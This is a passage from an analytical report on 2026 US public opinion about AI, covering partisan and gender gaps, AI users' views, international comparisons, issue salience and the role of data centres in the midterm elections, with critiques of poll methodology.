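The 5-point gap on the off switch could be due to chance. AIPI interviewed about 339 Republicans, and if it interviewed about as many Democrats, the margin of error on the gap is roughly 7 points after allowing for weighting. The 22-point gap that Labow reported on the pace of AI is far too large to be due to chance.

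Part of the difference comes from the questions. Nearly everyone agreed with the statement about the off switch, which left little room for the parties to differ, while people who were asked about pace could also answer "about right". The subject also matters, since President Trump had publicly objected to a slowdown, but no prominent politician campaigns against off switches. Republicans were also more supportive than Democrats of measures concerning national security, such as export limits.

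The AI Policy Institute called partisan differences "negligible" and described the 11-point gap on exports as the widest in its study, but the 17-point gap on a ban, also in its results, is wider. In the same survey, 63% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans said they would rather have no local data centre than one without AI rules.

Political scientists at UMass found a moderate partisan gap in April 2025, when 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict government regulation of AI. Eichen and colleagues concluded that the two parties were "of one mind", because party had no significant effect on support once they controlled for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. But ideology and party overlap so much that controlling for one removes much of the effect of the other.

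### Whether opinion is dividing as politicians take sides

Pollsters can show that the parties are moving apart only by asking the same question at least twice. The University of Maryland surveyed people on three of the same proposals in 2024 and 2025, and the gap between the parties shrank on all three. However, both surveys came before the 2026 disputes over data centres and a slowdown.

Politicians have divided mainly over data centres. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

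Data centres also produce the widest gap among the public in the table above. This fits the idea that voters follow their politicians, though politicians may equally be following their voters. But the parties have not taken opposite sides, because 52% of Republicans opposed a local data centre even though Trump has praised data centres.

Battiston and colleagues tested what happens when a politician makes AI an issue. They ran the experiment in October and early November 2024 and preregistered it, filing their plan before collecting the data. A random group of 3,304 people read nothing. The others read one of three statements by a fictitious politician. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced statement combined the two.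 All participants then said whether they would sign a petition and whether politicians should intervene.

| Statement | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene | Change in share willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. This is the opposite of polarisation, in which people move further towards the side they already favour. Battiston and colleagues argue that this helps to explain why parties have not built campaigns around AI. A party that raises the subject changes some opinions but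 does not gain more active supporters, and it cannot yet tell who the long-term winners and losers from AI will be.

The study is large, and its results were similar in all three countries, but it cannot show that AI will stay out of party conflict. Voters often take sides because a leader they like or dislike has done so, and they had no existing opinion of the study's fictitious politician. By contrast, mentioning Trump in the Demand Progress poll of November 2025 halved the share of Democrats who wanted to stop states from making AI laws. The study's statements were also about jobs, not safety or data centres, and their effect on policy views had disappeared about two months later, when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people again.

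### Women and men

Women are more worried about AI than men. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited. Navigator Research found in October that 45% of women were more anxious than hopeful and 21% were more hopeful, while men were almost evenly split, at 34% and 35%. Poll results conflict on whether young people worry less than older people.

The gap between women and men was wider among parents. Mothers were more anxious than hopeful, by 46% to 21%, while fathers were more hopeful than anxious, by 37% to 29%. Women with a college degree were more anxious (51%) than women in general, so a lack of education does not explain women's greater worry.

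The pattern extends beyond the United States. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) drew on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Women and people with lower incomes were substantially more concerned about AI's negative effects than respondents overall. Differences in income, job security and frequency of AI use may explain some of the gap between women and men.

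### People who use AI

Evidence on whether people who use AI worry less about it is mixed, because the results depend on what pollsters ask. Users feel better about AI in general. In Navigator's October poll, 26% of frequent users were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 58% of people who used AI rarely or never.

Regular use of AI makes much less difference to how much people worry about particular risks. Heavy users in Annenberg's 2026 survey were as likely as non-users to expect harm to privacy and jobs, and in YouGov's April 2023 poll frequent users were more concerned about extinction than people who never used AI. Similarly, Dreksler and colleagues' review of earlier research found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic overall but can be more worried about certain risks or uses.

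How often people use AI makes little difference to their views on regulation. In Navigator's poll, frequent users were almost as likely as respondents in general to want more of it. People who rely on a chatbot every day have seen its mistakes as well as its benefits, and may want rules for that reason.

### Other countries

Pew Research Center's 2025 international survey found that Americans were more concerned about AI than people in many of the other 24 countries it covered. Dreksler and colleagues reported that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. They also warned that the Global South is "starkly underrepresented" in surveys on AI.

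People who are less concerned about AI may still support restrictions on it. In the United States, people who feel hopeful about AI still want more regulation, and the same could be true elsewhere.

Comparing countries on restrictions is harder because pollsters in each have asked different questions. In ControlAI's British poll, 60% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI, while in the Future of Life Institute's American poll, 69% supported a ban on superintelligence. The 9-point difference is not evidence that Americans are stricter, because the American poll came a year later, surveyed only likely voters, used a different term and described a ban that could end.

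Battiston and colleagues avoided most of these problems by giving people in the United States, Germany and Italy the same questionnaire through the same panel company. Majorities in all three countries wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. But the question didn't specify what politicians should do, so the answers can't be used to compare support for slowing or banning AI across the three countries.

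AI is also a low priority for people outside the United States. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues used, people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), the economy, work, governance and safety were the top concerns across 107 countries and areas.

### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

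Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2026) asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, so the question does not prompt them to mention AI. Between April and October 2026, 1% or less gave answers in the category for the advancement of computers and technology, and AI had no category of its own. An NBC News poll in October offered AI data centres as an answer, and 3% chose them as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

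| Poll, 2026 | How many issues people could choose | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April–October | Most important problem, in their own words | 1% or less, for technology in general |
| Navigator Research, May, competitive districts | One | 1% |
| NBC News, October | One | 3%, for AI data centres |
| The Argument, May–June | Two | 6% |
| Navigator Research, October | Five | 21% |

The share of people who choose AI rises when they can pick more issues, which suggests that AI is a secondary concern for many people and the main concern for very few. A campaigner could therefore accurately quote the 21%, and an industry lobbyist the 1%.

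AI is becoming more important to voters, though. In Navigator's polls, the share choosing AI as one of the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. No other issue's share grew as much in 2026. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes but still far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%).

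In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff on which three issues they thought would be most important to voters in November. AI or data centres were named by 6% of them, and inflation and the cost of living by 93%.

What campaigners emphasise may affect how quickly voters come to care about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to get people involved. Messages about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. They also noted that few people searched online for "AI regulation" until news of suicides linked to chatbots spread in August 2025. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, and their aim was to find ways to mobilise the public, so their advice should be tested independently. Their advice fits Jain's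 view that voters respond to effects they can see.

### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, after a campaign in which many candidates attacked AI data centres. Commentators disagree about whether the issue affected how people voted.

Local ballots gave the clearest results. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counted 41 contests on data centres, and voters took the restrictive side in 40 of them. Reason counted two exceptions instead of one. Voters approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones. These votes had legal effects, so they are stronger evidence than a poll. But local measures tend to appear where a project has already caused a dispute, so the places that voted were not typical of the country. The results also show which side voters favoured rather than how much they cared,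 because people who came to the polls for other reasons could vote on data centres too.

Exit polls, which survey people who have just voted, came closer to measuring how much the issue mattered. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), over half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote, though other issues mattered more. This is compatible with NBC's 3%, since a voter can have several major factors but only one most important issue. But people are not very good at knowing why they voted as they did, and someone who dislikes data centres may call them a factor after choosing a candidate for other reasons.

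CBS News also reported that most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats, and concluded that the opposition benefited Democratic candidates. That does not follow, because Democrats were more likely to oppose data centres in the first place. Suppose there were equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, that they opposed data centres at the rates UMass found, and that everyone voted for their own party. The Democratic share of the votes cast by opponents would then be

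76 / (76 + 52) = 59%

although data centres had not changed a single vote. Most Republicans in the exit polls also opposed a local data centre, and they still voted mainly for Republicans.

The results for individual candidates are also inconclusive. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) noted that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had AI booster ratings. To show that they lost because they supported AI, Newsweek would have to compare them with Republicans who won in similar districts, many of whom may also have been boosters.

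Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, struggled to turn their money into victories. But Republicans in general had a bad year, and Reason pointed out that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason, which supports data centres but thinks the issue hurt Trump's party, suggested that Democrats could not stand out by opposing data centres because candidates of both parties had turned against them. Alternatively, Democrats in difficult races may have been more willing to try the message.

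Even if data centres did move votes, many of those voters may have had objections that could apply equally to a steelworks, rather than concerns about the risks of AI itself. In August, when UMass asked people why they opposed data centres, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life, including noise. Reason described higher electricity prices as voters' main worry about data centres.

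### Which party people trust

Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39% of adults trusted neither to handle it, and those who chose a party split almost evenly. A July survey of 3,554 adults by Pew Research Center (2026) apparently found that an even higher share sided with neither party. Katie Couric Media's *The First Big Poll of the 2026 Midterms Has Landed* reported that 51% did not agree with either party's approach to AI policy.

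On data centres, by contrast, Democrats may have a clear advantage. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) described a Hart Research exit poll that put them 21 points ahead among voters in battleground contests. Climate Power, the advocacy group that publicised the result, has an interest in persuading Democrats to campaign on the subject. The poll also covered only battlegrounds, so it doesn't show that the national tie on AI has ended.

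In AIPI's June poll, 74% of voters said AI would become a more important political issue. People can predict this about politics in general without expecting AI to decide their own vote.
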